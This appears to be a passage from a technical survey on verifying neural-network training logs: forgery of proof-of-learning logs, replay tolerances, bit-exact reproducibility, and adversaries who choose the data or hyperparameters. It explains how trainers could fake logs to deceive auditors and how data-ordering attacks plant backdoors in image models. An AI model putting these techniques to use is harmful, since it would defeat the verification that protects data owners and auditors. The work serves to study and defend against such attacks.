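Baluta also tried larger samples. LeNet5 passed at all 25 checkpoints with 600 minibatches and with 800, which is 51,200 images or 85% of MNIST. ResNet-mini, tested on CIFAR10, passed at all five checkpoints tested at each size. However, 800 full minibatches would need more images than CIFAR10's training set contains. A repeated image would have prevented a pass, so the 800-minibatch test must have used fewer images or taken some from CIFAR10's separate test set.

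For LeNet5 on all of MNIST, the table would have 60,000 columns and 61,706 rows, leaving a margin of 1,706. If the last bits were random, Demin's formula would put the chance of failure below 1 in 2^1706. But an ordinary fault in training could use up that margin. In networks with the common ReLU activation, a neuron can stop responding to any input, and the gradients for all the parameters attached to it are then zero. The largest layer of LeNet5 has 120 neurons with 485 parameters attached to each. If four of them stopped responding, 1,940 rows would contain only zeros and the network could not pass the test. The larger networks have much wider margins.

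The experiments covered only about the first five epochs of training. Gradients usually shrink as a model learns its examples, so later checkpoints are more likely to contain the zero columns that make the test inconclusive.

### The cost of testing a whole log

With n parameters and m examples, Gaussian elimination takes time proportional to at most n × m². Doubling the examples should therefore quadruple the running time. When Baluta doubled the sample, the average time for LeNet5 rose from about 23 seconds to 92. For ResNet-mini it rose nearly sevenfold, partly because the larger experiments kept their data on network storage.

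At these rates, testing one LeNet5 checkpoint against all of MNIST would take about two minutes on Baluta's 80-core machine, and testing every checkpoint in an epoch of 938 steps would take about 33 hours. For VGG-mini and all of CIFAR10, one checkpoint would take about ten hours and a full epoch about eleven months, although several machines could share the work. A dispute over one picture requires at least a full epoch of tests. The log also has to contain every checkpoint, but trainers commonly save one every 100 or 1,000 steps.

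The verifier can reduce the work by using only some of the parameters. Adding rows cannot make independent columns dependent, so if 30,000 of VGG-mini's 5.7 million rows give full rank for a sample of 25,600 images, all 5.7 million do too. A poor choice of rows might make the test inconclusive, but it cannot produce a false pass.

Demin proves that a version of this shortcut almost never loses rank. The verifier adds up random groups of rows, rather than selecting individual rows, until there are slightly more sums than columns. With 40 more sums than columns, a full-rank table has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing full rank. Computing the sums takes considerable work, but for VGG-mini and 25,600 images, the final table is over 200 times smaller than the original.

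Faster elimination programs exist. In *A parallel algorithm for Gaussian elimination over finite fields*, Linton, Nebe and colleagues (2018) processed a random binary matrix with a million rows and columns in 520 minutes on 64 processor cores with 512 GB of memory. A run of that size would be enough for one checkpoint of a model trained on a million examples, once the verifier had computed the examples' gradients and reduced the table to about a million rows.

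Datasets for language models are much larger. Baluta gives the example of T5-base, a language model with about 220 million parameters, and C4, a collection of web text with an estimated 365 million records. The records outnumber the parameters, so the test could not pass whatever the gradients were. A larger model could have enough parameters, but even the smallest usable table for C4 would have 365 million rows and as many columns, and take up about 17 petabytes. If the running time grew with the cube of the table's width, the machine that Linton and colleagues used would need about 48,000 years to test a single checkpoint.

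## How close two updates must be to count as the same

A verifier who replays a training step has to set a tolerance, usually written ε, for how far the result may lie from the logged checkpoint. Baluta's proof sets it at zero, while proof-of-learning allows a small positive value because computers round differently. A minibatch can pass under one tolerance and fail under another, so whether a post-deployment adversary can cheat depends on which tolerance the verifier uses.

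In the earlier case with four examples, changing the gradient of example 4 to (−1, 3) removed the exact forgery. Examples 1 and 2 still move the parameters from (5, 5) to (4.95, 4.95), but examples 3 and 4 now move them to (4.95, 4.90). The two results are 0.05 apart, so a verifier accepts the replacement if its tolerance is 0.1 but rejects it if its tolerance is 0.01.

Most researchers measure the gap between two updates as a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Baluta often reports the largest difference in any single parameter instead. For large models, the two measures can differ widely. If each of LeNet5's 61,706 parameters were off by 0.0001, the largest difference would be 0.0001 but the Euclidean distance would be about 0.025.

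### Searching for a near match

Thudi and colleagues introduced a simple way to look for approximate forgeries, known as greedy search. To remove a record from one training step, the trainer does the following:

1. Pick a random pool of examples from the dataset, leaving out the disputed record.
2. Draw a number of random minibatches from the pool.
3. Compute the update that each minibatch would produce and keep the one that lands nearest the logged checkpoint.

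With 400 candidate minibatches per step, removing a record that appeared in ten epochs takes 4,000 trial updates. On LeNet5 and MNIST, with minibatches of 1,000 images, the best candidates produced checkpoints about 10^−6 from the true one. Small minibatches gave far larger errors. The size of the pool mattered less, and even a pool of 1,000 images gave errors below 10^−4. Then swapping single images in the best minibatch reduced the error only slightly, and the improvement levelled off after fewer than ten swaps.

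Later researchers changed how to search for replacement records but didn't get much closer to the target update. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* reduced the computation by reusing replacements for many records. Zhang and colleagues replaced each unwanted record with its nearest neighbour from the same class. Suliman and colleagues found that both methods perform about as well as the original method.

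Large minibatches help the forger because the average of many random gradients tends to be close to the average over all possible data. In Thudi and colleagues' proof, the probability that a minibatch of b examples gives an update further than ε from the overall average is at most σ²/(bε²), where σ² is the variance of the update from a single example, summed over all parameters. Two minibatches whose updates are both within ε of the average have updates within 2ε of each other, so each can replace the other under a tolerance of 2ε.

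For any tolerance above zero, some batch size makes forgery likely, but this argument does not apply at zero tolerance. Making the tolerance ten times smaller requires a batch a hundred times larger for the same guarantee, and a real dataset may not contain that many examples.

*The Measure of Deception* bounds the volume of the set of data points, real or invented, whose gradients come within ε of a target. For a broad class of smooth models, this volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the point hardly changes its gradient. If d − r were 10, making the tolerance ε 100 times smaller would shrink the bound by a factor of ten billion. This favours the verifier because a random data point is very unlikely to match the target this closely, although a forger can still search deliberately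 for one that does.

### The case for zero tolerance

Baluta argues that a verifier has no reason to accept a near match. Once the random seed, software and hardware are fixed, training is deterministic, so an honest replay should reproduce every bit. She also tested whether a tiny error is harmless and found that it grows.

She trained pairs of models on identical minibatches, starting from parameters that differed by between 2 × 10^−14 and 5 × 10^−14 only because of summation order. After one epoch, the largest difference in any parameter was between 0.0003 and 0.002. After five epochs, it was between 0.003 and 0.006, about a hundred billion times the initial difference.

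She then ran the greedy search on the three networks from her unforgeability tests, took the best forgery at each of 25 checkpoints, and continued training from the forged parameters with the original minibatches. For LeNet5 and ResNet-mini, the distance from the original run grew over the next 3,000 steps. For VGG-mini, it shrank at first and took about 8,000 steps to exceed its starting value. Raising the number of candidates from 400 to 800 doubled the running time but reduced the average error by less than 10^−5. Even her closest forgery differed from the original by 0.00016 in at least one parameter.

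*The Measure of Deception* proves that errors need not grow when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. If the learning rate is small enough and the later replacements are close enough, the final parameters differ by less than the first mismatch between gradients. Deep neural networks rarely have bowl-shaped losses, so Baluta's experiments are a better guide to them.

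Her experiments show that a model with nearly the right parameters is a different model, and that the difference can be detected by comparing parameters after further training. But this doesn't help the verifier distinguish forgery from honest noise, because the honest rounding errors grew too. A forger also doesn't need to continue training from the forged parameters. The forged log keeps the original checkpoints, so an error at step 12 doesn't affect the replay of step 13.

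Error growth matters more when the log leaves out checkpoints, because the verifier must then allow for all the noise that builds up between saved checkpoints. In Baluta's experiment, honest noise after a full epoch was already larger than the initial error of her best forgery. A verifier can therefore use a much tighter tolerance when the log contains every checkpoint.

### How much honest replays differ

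Suliman and colleagues agree that a verifier with the original hardware and software can insist on zero error, and that high-stakes uses such as medical models may require it. But they object that the verifier often has a different machine, and an honest trainer would then fail a zero-error test. They propose setting the tolerance no higher than the reproduction error, which is the difference that honest replays produce.

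To measure how much a replayed training step can differ from the original, researchers trained four networks, replayed each logged step ten times and kept the largest Euclidean distance from the logged checkpoint.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest error for any network was about 10^−6, and LeNet5's was about 10^−8. Increasing the batch size from 50 to 2,000 changed the error by at most a factor of ten, and larger networks did not consistently have larger errors. Precision had a much stronger effect, with larger errors in the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16.

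| Network | Dataset | Parameters | Largest error, float16 | Largest error, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Adult (tabular records) | 1,601 | 0.000004 | 0.00012 |
| LeNet5 | MNIST | 61,706 | 0.000009 | 0.000066 |
| Transformer | IMDB (film reviews) | 657,758 | 0.000047 | not given |
| VGG-mini | CIFAR10 | 5,742,986 | 0.000074 | 0.0006 |

They also moved LeNet5 logs between two types of NVIDIA graphics processor, an RTX 4090 and an older Tesla V100. With normal settings, the error was about 10^−8 on the original type and 10^−7 on the other. The deterministic setting fixes the order of addition. This removes the error on the original type, but it raised the error on the other to 10^−6 because each type has its own fixed order.

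When the existing attacks had to replace every example in a minibatch, their errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit and float16 training, and about 100 times in bfloat16. Replacing a single example was easier because all the others could stay. The errors then ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest error, except with bfloat16 and minibatches of 100, where they were either about the same size as the honest error or ten times larger.

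The attacks work best on single examples, as in a dispute over one photograph. Even then, the trainer would have to replace the photograph in every epoch, and the errors varied so much during training that at least one step would probably have an error large enough to notice. These measurements apply only to attacks that search the existing dataset. Suliman and colleagues show that, in theory, some invented examples can match a gradient exactly.

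Choosing a tolerance is still difficult in practice. Suppose a verifier with an RTX 4090 measures an error of 10^−8 on its own machine and uses that as the tolerance. An honest trainer who used a V100 with the deterministic setting would fail, because their update would differ from the verifier's by 10^−6. Raising the tolerance to 10^−6 would let this trainer pass, but it would also admit forgeries with errors as small as those Thudi and colleagues reported for LeNet5. Suliman and colleagues got much larger errors when they ran the attack themselves, so forgeries that close may be hard to find, but the verifier would have no margin left against them.

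### Replays that match on every bit

The dispute over tolerance would largely disappear if different machines could produce identical results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved this for three types of NVIDIA processor. They considered a client who pays a company to train a model and later asks an auditor to repeat the training on different hardware.

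In one method, the trainer and the auditor both compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Differences between processors usually affect only the last digits, which the rounding removes. Rounding fails when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, for example, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the log, which in this example means rounding 2.5001 down to 2.

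If the auditor copied every rounding decision the trainer made, it would create new errors. Suppose the trainer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, while the auditor gets 1.9999. If the auditor also rounded down, it would end up with 1. The trainer avoids this by recording a direction only when its result is far enough from a number that the shorter format can store. Otherwise, it records that the auditor should round normally.

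The researchers tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The method gave identical parameters for every pairing of an A40, a Titan Xp and an RTX 2080 Ti, whereas rounding without the log did not. The auditor needed the log for only about 25 values per step with ResNet-50 and 21 with GPT-2, but nobody could predict which ones, so the trainer had to record a decision for every rounded value. For ResNet-50, the log took up more than 90 megabytes per step, or over seven terabytes for all 100 epochs. The method also increased the trainer's running time by 20 to 40% and the auditor's by 30 to 70%.

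Exact agreement makes the comparison simpler. The trainer and auditor can exchange short cryptographic fingerprints of their checkpoints. A fingerprint changes completely if a single bit of the checkpoint differs. If the final fingerprints differ, the trainer and auditor can compare the ones from halfway through and keep halving the remaining stretch until they find the first step that differs. In a run with 1,024 fingerprints, this takes about ten comparisons. With a nonzero tolerance, they would have to compare the parameters themselves.

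Another solution is to make every machine add numbers in the same order, so that no log of rounding decisions is needed. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a software library that does this for common machine learning operations. Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, then used it to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone can replay a step of this run on a single NVIDIA processor, an Apple computer or an ordinary CPU and get the same bits as the original cluster of 48 processors.

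Achieving this agreement made training 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software. A version in 16-bit arithmetic would have been about 12 times slower on a single machine with eight processors, so the team did most of the multiplication with 8-bit integers. The final loss differed by about 0.2, on a value of 2.6, from that of a standard 16-bit run on the same data. Requiring an exact match therefore affected which model the team could practically train, as well as how anyone could check it.

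In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) reduced the overhead by making the sums exact, so their order no longer matters. They use a 4-bit number format whose values have so few digits that the processor can usually add them without rounding. Their software checks whether this holds for each result and recomputes the result exactly if the check is inconclusive. They trained a model with eight billion parameters for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA processors, and the parameters matched bit for bit. With the manufacturers' own software, the losses differed from the first step onward, by as much as 20%.

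At the larger input sizes tested, exact sums increased the time per step by 12 to 61%. That is far less than the slowdown in *OPEN-1B*, but the test covered only 200 steps, compared with 80,957 in a full run.

Some developers of leading models have also removed randomness from their training software. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the system that trained DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic end to end. Donaghy and colleagues warn that determinism means only that the same machine repeats its own results. A verifier with different hardware needs the stronger property that *OPEN-1B* and *CertiSum* provide.

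These projects make zero tolerance more realistic, but only for trainers who prepare for it. A verifier can't apply the new methods to an old log if the original software chose the order of its additions at runtime and didn't record it. Reproducing a step exactly also doesn't prove that the step can't be forged, because RepOps still rounds many of its sums and Baluta's proof covers only sums without rounding.

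### When the trainer can raise the tolerance

If the tolerance depends on how noisy honest training is, a trainer can gain room to cheat by making honest training noisier. Switching LeNet5 from 32-bit arithmetic to bfloat16 raised its reproduction error several thousandfold, and the switch would not look suspicious because bfloat16 is common. Larger minibatches don't add much noise, but they let the greedy search get closer to its target.

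A lower learning rate shrinks the forger's error proportionally. In the four-example case, reducing the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 cuts the distance between the two results from 0.05 to 0.0005, even though the gradients match no better. So a strict tolerance may become loose when the learning rate is lowered.

Precision, batch size and learning rate are all fixed in the setup phase, so a post-deployment adversary can no longer change them. Hardware is easier to overlook. Suppose the published log does not name the processor, and a replay on the verifier's RTX 4090 differs from the logged result by 10^−6. The trainer can then claim to have used a V100 that it has since scrapped. A verifier without a V100 can't test this claim, which is consistent with the measurements of Suliman and colleagues. To prevent this, the trainer has to publish the processor type, software versions and precision with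 the log, and the verifier has to set the tolerance before replaying any steps.

Even an exact method can leave the trainer some choice. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the auditor follows the trainer's rounding log, so a dishonest trainer could choose which way to round borderline values. With n such values, the trainer could search 2^n possible models for one with a property it wanted. The researchers consider the danger small because all of these models still come from the agreed data and settings. They also found that differences between processors changed a model less than shuffling the order of its training data did.

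They add that few values are close enough to a boundary to matter. That is true of a single step, but 25 values per step would add up to about two million over the full ResNet-50 run. The trainer could not try every combination, and each choice has a tiny effect, but nobody has shown how far a trainer could steer a model by making many such choices. An auditor can at least count the corrections and treat a log with far more than 25 per step as suspicious.

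A pre-deployment adversary can get a wider tolerance without tampering with a log or lying about its hardware. Before training starts, it can choose a noisy format and a rare processor, declare both, and receive the tolerance that an honest trainer with the same equipment would need. The verifier can't tighten that tolerance afterwards without also failing the honest trainer, so it would have to set rules for the arithmetic before the run begins.

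## The adversary who also sets the dataset and hyperparameters

Baluta defines a pre-deployment adversary as one who can manipulate both the dataset and the training hyperparameters, whereas the adversary in her forgery game cannot influence the setup phase. A verifier who replays a pre-deployment adversary's log therefore checks each step under settings that the adversary chose.

Before training, the adversary can choose a dataset and settings that will make the log easy to falsify. It can also train however it likes, release only the final parameters, and make up a dataset and a log when somebody complains, as the company with the image generator could have done between January and September.

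Baluta warns that even if a log is unforgeable with respect to the declared dataset, a different dataset with different hyperparameters could produce the same checkpoints. The verifier would test every step, find no forgery and still have the wrong dataset. She presents this as a theoretical possibility and leaves open whether anyone can do it at high precision.

Two weaker adversaries have only part of this freedom. One can invent examples for a log whose checkpoints are already public, and the other can choose the order of the data while training.

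| Adversary | Checkpoints | Examples | Order of examples | Hyperparameters and initial parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-deployment | Already public | Released dataset only | Can misreport it afterwards | Fixed |
| Inventor of examples | Already public | Anything in a valid format | Can misreport it afterwards | Fixed |
| Chooser of the order | Result from the chosen order | Agreed dataset only | Chooses it during training | Fixed |
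| Pre-deployment | Result from the chosen setup | Anything in a valid format | Chooses it | Chooses them |

### Inventing examples for a fixed log

In the game that Suliman and colleagues use, the checkpoints are fixed but the replacement minibatch may contain any valid example. Linear regression shows how much this freedom helps the adversary. The model multiplies each input value by a parameter and adds the results to get its prediction, w·x. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for an example (x, y) is (w·x − y)x, the prediction error times the input.

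Suppose the parameters are w = (1, 0) and the trainer used the record x = (2, 1) with the label y = 1. The prediction is 2, the error is 1 and the gradient is (2, 1). An invented record, x = (4, 2) with y = 3.5, gives a prediction of 4, an error of 0.5 and the same gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, either record moves the parameters to (0.8, −0.1), so the forgery is exact. The LSB test can't rule out this forgery, because it covers only the examples the verifier puts in its table.

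*The Measure of Deception* derives every match of this kind. The invented input has to be a multiple αx of the original input x, and each nonzero α has exactly one label that works. Here the label is 2α − 1/α, which gives 3.5 for α = 2 and −1 for α = ½. An adversary can directly calculate any of the infinitely many matches.

Most of these matches hold for only one step. After the step to (0.8, −0.1), the real record has the gradient (1, 0.5) and the invented one has (−2, −1). The exception is α = −1, which gives the mirrored record x = (−2, −1) with y = −1. Its error and input both have the opposite sign to the real record's, so the two gradients are equal for any parameters. A trainer could use the real record in every epoch, declare a dataset that contains the mirrored record instead, and publish a log that replays exactly.

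This trick depends on how simple the model is. Most regression models also have a bias, a parameter that they add to every prediction. The gradient for the bias is the error itself, so a replacement must have the same error as the original, including its sign. *The Measure of Deception* shows that the original record is then the only match. But this protection applies only to minibatches of one. Take the same parameters and a bias of 0:

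| Minibatch | Records | Errors | Sum of gradients, with the bias last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | (2, 1) with y = 1; (0, 1) with y = −1 | 1 and 1 | (2, 2, 2) |
| Invented | (3, 1) with y = 2; (−1, 1) with y = −2 | 1 and 1 | (2, 2, 2) |

These matches are easy to find because any number can serve as an input or a label. Images are more restrictive, since pixel values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255 and each label must name one class. Suliman and colleagues wrote exact forgery for fully connected networks as a system of linear equations. The system can have infinitely many solutions, but they found it hard to get one that is also a valid minibatch. They conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression. The conjecture is unproven, and it gives less assurance against forgery for tabular data with continuous values.

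Baluta likewise knew of no evidence that invented data could match a neural network's gradient at high precision. If the adversary had to invent a different record for each step that used the disputed one, a record used in ten epochs would leave ten invented records in the declared dataset, each appearing in only one epoch. A verifier who expects every example to appear once per epoch would notice them.

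### Choosing the order during training

An adversary can also do harm with a dataset that everybody has agreed on. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues changed only the order in which a model received its training data. Order matters because each step changes the point at which the next gradient is computed. Over N steps with learning rate η, starting from θ₁, the parameters end at approximately:

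θ₁ − η Σ ∇L_j(θ₁) + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} ∇∇L_j(θ₁) ∇L_k(θ₁)

L_j is the loss on the minibatch at step j, and ∇∇L_j describes how its gradient changes as the parameters move. The first sum is the same for any order of the minibatches, but the double sum depends on the order because it pairs each minibatch with the ones before it.

For example, take a model with a single parameter θ = 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and two examples whose gradients are θ − 1 and θ + 1. If the trainer uses them in that order, θ moves to 0.1 and then to −0.01. In the opposite order it moves to −0.1 and then to 0.01. The later example has slightly more influence, and an attacker can build up many such effects.

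Shumailov and colleagues assumed an intruder in the storage or data-loading software who may be unable to see the model. The intruder trains a smaller stand-in model on the same data, watches for one epoch, and then sorts the examples by how badly the stand-in predicts them. The intruder can rearrange whole minibatches or regroup the examples into new ones. Either way, every example still appears once per epoch. The table gives test accuracy under four sorting rules.

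| Dataset | Normal training | Minibatches rearranged | Examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews (news articles) | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

For photographs, even the figures in the last column overstate the attacked models' performance. They come from the first epoch, when the attacker was only observing, and in nearly all later epochs the models did little better than guessing. A single attacked epoch could also set training back for more than 90 epochs. However, reordering whole minibatches barely affected the news classifier, so the damage depends on the task.

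The more worrying attack plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. Normally an attacker adds images with the pattern and a false label to the training data. Shumailov and colleagues instead looked for ordinary images whose combined gradient was close to that of the doctored images. They drew 300 random minibatches at a time and kept the best match. Thudi and colleagues later adapted this method into their greedy search for forgeries.

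When the attacker had full access to the model and training used minibatches of 32, a flag-like pattern made the model choose the attacker's class for 91% of test images, compared with 11% after normal training. Accuracy on unmarked images fell from about 80% to 78%. Another pattern, nine white lines, worked for 34% of images, and results for the flag varied widely with the class the attacker chose.

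The trainer in such a run really used the minibatches it logged, so every entry in the log is true and the log passes an exact replay. Every step in it may also be unforgeable. A verifier can correctly establish that the trainer used only clean images and still certify a model with a backdoor. Baluta's game avoids this problem by having the verifier draw the minibatches. In a real dispute the trainer has drawn them, and *zkUnlearner* identifies this control over randomness as the root cause of forgery as well.

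Training should use each image once per epoch, so counting how often each one appears could expose some of these attacks. The backdoor method may repeat some images and leave out others, but the attacks that only slow or ruin training still use every image once. Shumailov and colleagues therefore want developers to show where the randomness behind their minibatches came from.

An adversary who controls the dataset doesn't need to order the data cleverly. When Shumailov and colleagues put the pattern directly into the training data, the backdoor worked on 99.7% of images. The adversary can also use wrong labels, and Nguyen and colleagues test their own check with 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped. A replay accepts such data because it checks the arithmetic, not the quality of the examples.

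### Settings that make the data irrelevant

An adversary can also cheat by choosing the hyperparameters, because some settings produce the same checkpoint from almost any data. For example, a tiny learning rate can make updates so small that they are lost to rounding. The closest 32-bit floating-point number below 1.0 is about 0.99999994, so subtracting less than half the gap, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, leaves a weight of 1.0 unchanged.

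Suppose a parameter equals 1.0 and two minibatches have average gradients of 0.1 and 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, they would move the parameter to 0.99 and 0.98. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the updates are 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁸, and both round away and leave the parameter at 1.0, so the next checkpoints are bit-for-bit identical even though the gradients differ. Small parameters are harder to freeze because floating-point numbers are spaced more closely near zero. A parameter near 0.001 stays unchanged only if the update is below about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

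It is debatable whether swapping these minibatches counts as cheating. If a photograph appeared only in steps that left every parameter unchanged, the trainer would have ended up with the same model without it, so the swap doesn't harm someone who wants the photograph's influence removed. But a photographer who objects to the copying of her work still has a complaint, and a trainer who denies having used the picture is lying. Data non-repudiation concerns whether data was used, so by that standard the swap is a successful cheat.

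The argument that no harm was done also assumes that the trainer is honest about the initial parameters. If training doesn't change the parameters, a good final model must already have been good at the start. A trainer could train privately on the photograph, declare the result as the initial parameters, and log a run with a learning rate too low to change them. Replaying that log with any dataset would reproduce the same parameters exactly.

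*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual safeguard. If the trainer claims to have started from random parameters, the verifier runs a statistical test to see whether they look random. If the trainer started from an existing model, it has to prove where that model came from.

Random-looking parameters can still be chosen deliberately. *The Measure of Deception* gives the example of a one-parameter model whose loss has low points near −2 and 2. When the model started at 0.0001, almost exactly between them, 20 updates took it to −2. Changing only the first data point from −0.5 to 0.2 took it to 2 instead. A trainer who picks such a starting value can decide the outcome by changing one data point.

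The loss function gives the trainer even more control. Chang and colleagues describe an attack that adds a term measuring the distance to a model the trainer wants to reach. With enough weight on this term, training reaches that model regardless of the data. In the extreme case, the loss contains only this term. If a parameter θ starts at 5 and the trainer wants 4.6, the loss is ½(θ − 4.6)². The gradient is 0.4, so with a learning rate of 1 the first step reaches 4.6. This step follows the declared rule exactly and would pass a replay with zero tolerance.

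Jia and colleagues would reject a log whose loss function contains the target model. Chang and colleagues object that a verifier who receives the training code as an executable program may not notice it. Either way, Baluta's open question needs a limit on the hyperparameters, because a pre-deployment adversary who can use any loss function can reach any model from any dataset. It is harder to determine whether the adversary can do so with settings that an honest trainer might have chosen.

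### Free choice of batch size

An adversary who sets the hyperparameters can choose an unusually large minibatch without necessarily looking suspicious. Large minibatches make approximate forgery easier, and Thudi and colleagues asked how much a trainer with unlimited data could gain from them.

Their theorem assumes that the trainer can choose the batch size and keep collecting data from the same source indefinitely, and that any particular example has zero probability of being drawn. Under these assumptions, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger finite dataset that a completely separate dataset can forge. This means that for every log of the larger dataset, there is a log with the same checkpoints that uses none of the larger dataset's examples.

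The proof builds on their single-step bound, q = σ²/(bε²), on the chance that a minibatch's update is further than ε from the average. If the separate dataset contains n minibatches, the probability that it can forge all m steps of one log within a tolerance of 2ε is at least:

[(1 − q)(1 − qⁿ)]^m

The factor 1 − q accounts for the true minibatch being close to the average, and 1 − qⁿ accounts for at least one replacement being close to it. For a log of 1,000 steps and a reasonably large n, q = 0.001 guarantees a success rate of only about 37%, while q = 0.0001 guarantees about 90%. If σ² is 1 and the tolerance is 0.02, reaching q = 0.0001 requires minibatches of 100 million examples. The theorem covers every possible log, which requires even larger minibatches. The bound is conservative, so smaller minibatches might be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't show this.

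Suliman and colleagues object that no trainer can collect data forever, and that only a finite number of digital images exist. The theorem also leaves out much of what a pre-deployment adversary can do, because it assumes that both logs have the same initial parameters and other hyperparameters. Thudi and colleagues leave the case in which these differ to future work. The theorem covers only a larger dataset that contains the original one, so it does not show that a trainer can forge the log of a dataset it has already used.

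### How researchers faked proof-of-learning logs

Attacks on proof-of-learning show what an adversary can achieve in practice by controlling the dataset and hyperparameters. In these attacks, the adversary has stolen the final model and wants to forge a training log that ends at that model.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, let the thief alter the dataset, an ability they call essential to their attacks. They made up a series of checkpoints between random-looking initial parameters and the stolen model, spaced so closely that each gap fitted within the verifier's tolerance. They then altered training images slightly until the gradients were almost zero. When a verifier replayed the training from one checkpoint, the parameters would barely change, so they would end up close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

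The honest CIFAR-10 log in the experiments had 78,000 steps. Fake logs with 1,000 to 4,000 steps passed verification and took less time to make than the original, and the changes to the images were invisible. The attack also worked when the honest trainer used one half of CIFAR-10 and the thief used the other, so a verifier couldn't expose the fake by looking for altered copies of the trainer's images.

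Zhang and colleagues point out that a verifier who already knew the dataset could easily stop the attack by checking that nobody had changed the data. They consider it realistic that the verifier would not know the dataset. In their example, two hospitals share patient data, and one later claims the other's model as its own. Both hospitals know the data, but the verifier settling the dispute has never seen it.

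In another of their attacks, the thief trains normally from a new starting point, then alters the images in the last step so that they move the parameters all the way to those of the stolen model. The attack failed on CIFAR-10, where its error was 0.28, compared with 0.03 for the honest log. Fang and colleagues couldn't make it work either. They argue that an image with 3,072 values cannot control the 270,000 parameters of ResNet-20. That argument is weaker for a whole minibatch, since 128 images have 393,216 values. But pixel values must be whole numbers, and neither team found a combination that worked.

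Fang and colleagues also found that the successful fakes relied on a lenient verifier. Zhang and colleagues had set the interval between checkpoints to 100 steps, which requires a loose tolerance, although the verifier should choose the interval. When Fang and colleagues reduced both the interval and the tolerance tenfold on CIFAR-100, the attack stopped working.

They then found an attack that takes less computation and needs no altered images. The thief declares a learning rate close to zero, so the replayed updates are tiny whatever the data, even if it is random. Making up each checkpoint takes no more computation than running the model once. Unlike the checkpoints for the frozen parameter at 1.0, these don't result from the declared steps. A verifier with zero tolerance would therefore catch the thief, because the declared steps don't account for the changes between checkpoints.

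If a verifier replays only the largest updates in each epoch, hyperparameters can determine which steps it checks. Fang and colleagues used a high learning rate to produce five large, genuine updates per epoch and fabricated the rest, so a verifier that replayed the five largest never checked a fabricated one.

### Answers to these attacks

Fang and colleagues' main repair scales the tolerance to the size of the step. The verifier accepts a replay only if its distance from the logged checkpoint is smaller than both the logged update and the recomputed one. Suppose a trainer fabricates two checkpoints that are 0.005 apart and declares a learning rate that produces an update of 0.000001. A fixed tolerance of 0.008 would accept this step, but the new rule rejects it because the mismatch, about 0.005, far exceeds the recomputed update. An honest step of length 0.005 with an error of 0.000001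 still passes. The rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, though Fang and colleagues could not prove it would stop every future one. They also recommend that trainers commit to their data and timestamp their logs.

A thief could avoid all these checks by finding a genuine training run that ends at the stolen model. Fang and colleagues tested whether reordering the original data could produce such a run. They took untrained models and models trained for 200 epochs, and tried one step with each training image. Every step moved the model further from the target. They also tried inventing data that would move the model to the target, but reducing the distance tended to increase the ordinary training loss. These results make such a run look unlikely but don't rule it out, because a successful run might first move away from the target.

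A dishonest trainer is better placed than this thief because the trainer has the whole original log. Cost also matters less to the trainer. Chang and colleagues assume that an attacker can't find data that produces a chosen update for less than the cost of an ordinary training step, and they set aside any attack that costs more than honest training. That makes sense in an ownership dispute, because a thief could train a new model for less than such an attack would cost. But a company facing a large copyright claim might be willing to pay ten times the cost of training for a log that omits the disputed work.

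Chang and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need the training data. The verifier takes stretches of the logged run and constructs artificial data that would lead the model along a similar path. It then trains new models on the artificial data and measures their accuracy on real test data. A genuine log should yield more useful data than a fake one, so if two parties claim the same model, the verifier favours the one whose log gives the higher accuracy. The method caught the earlier attacks in their experiments, but it ranks rival logs and was not designed to detect whether one photograph is missing from an otherwise genuine run.

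More recent proposals assume a stronger adversary, but one that still doesn't control the whole setup. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the trainer controls the training script, the data pipeline, memory and storage, while the verifier has the full initial state. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists using forbidden examples and altering hyperparameters among the ways a trainer might cheat, and detects altered settings by comparing them with a declared manifest. This catches a trainer who departs from the manifest, but a pre-deployment adversary may have written the manifest.

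## Why the fixed-dataset proof does not carry over

When a checkpoint passes the LSB test, no other minibatch from the declared dataset, D, could have produced the same update. But a pre-deployment adversary may have trained on a different dataset, D′, which the test does not check. If D′ leads to the same checkpoints, every step of the log can be unforgeable with respect to D and still be explained by training on D′. Whether such a D′ exists depends on how much its data must differ from D, and researchers have only partly answered that question.

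### The missing premise

A verifier who combines a replay with the LSB test reasons as follows:

1. The logged minibatch, which comes from D, produces the next checkpoint.
2. No other minibatch from D produces it.
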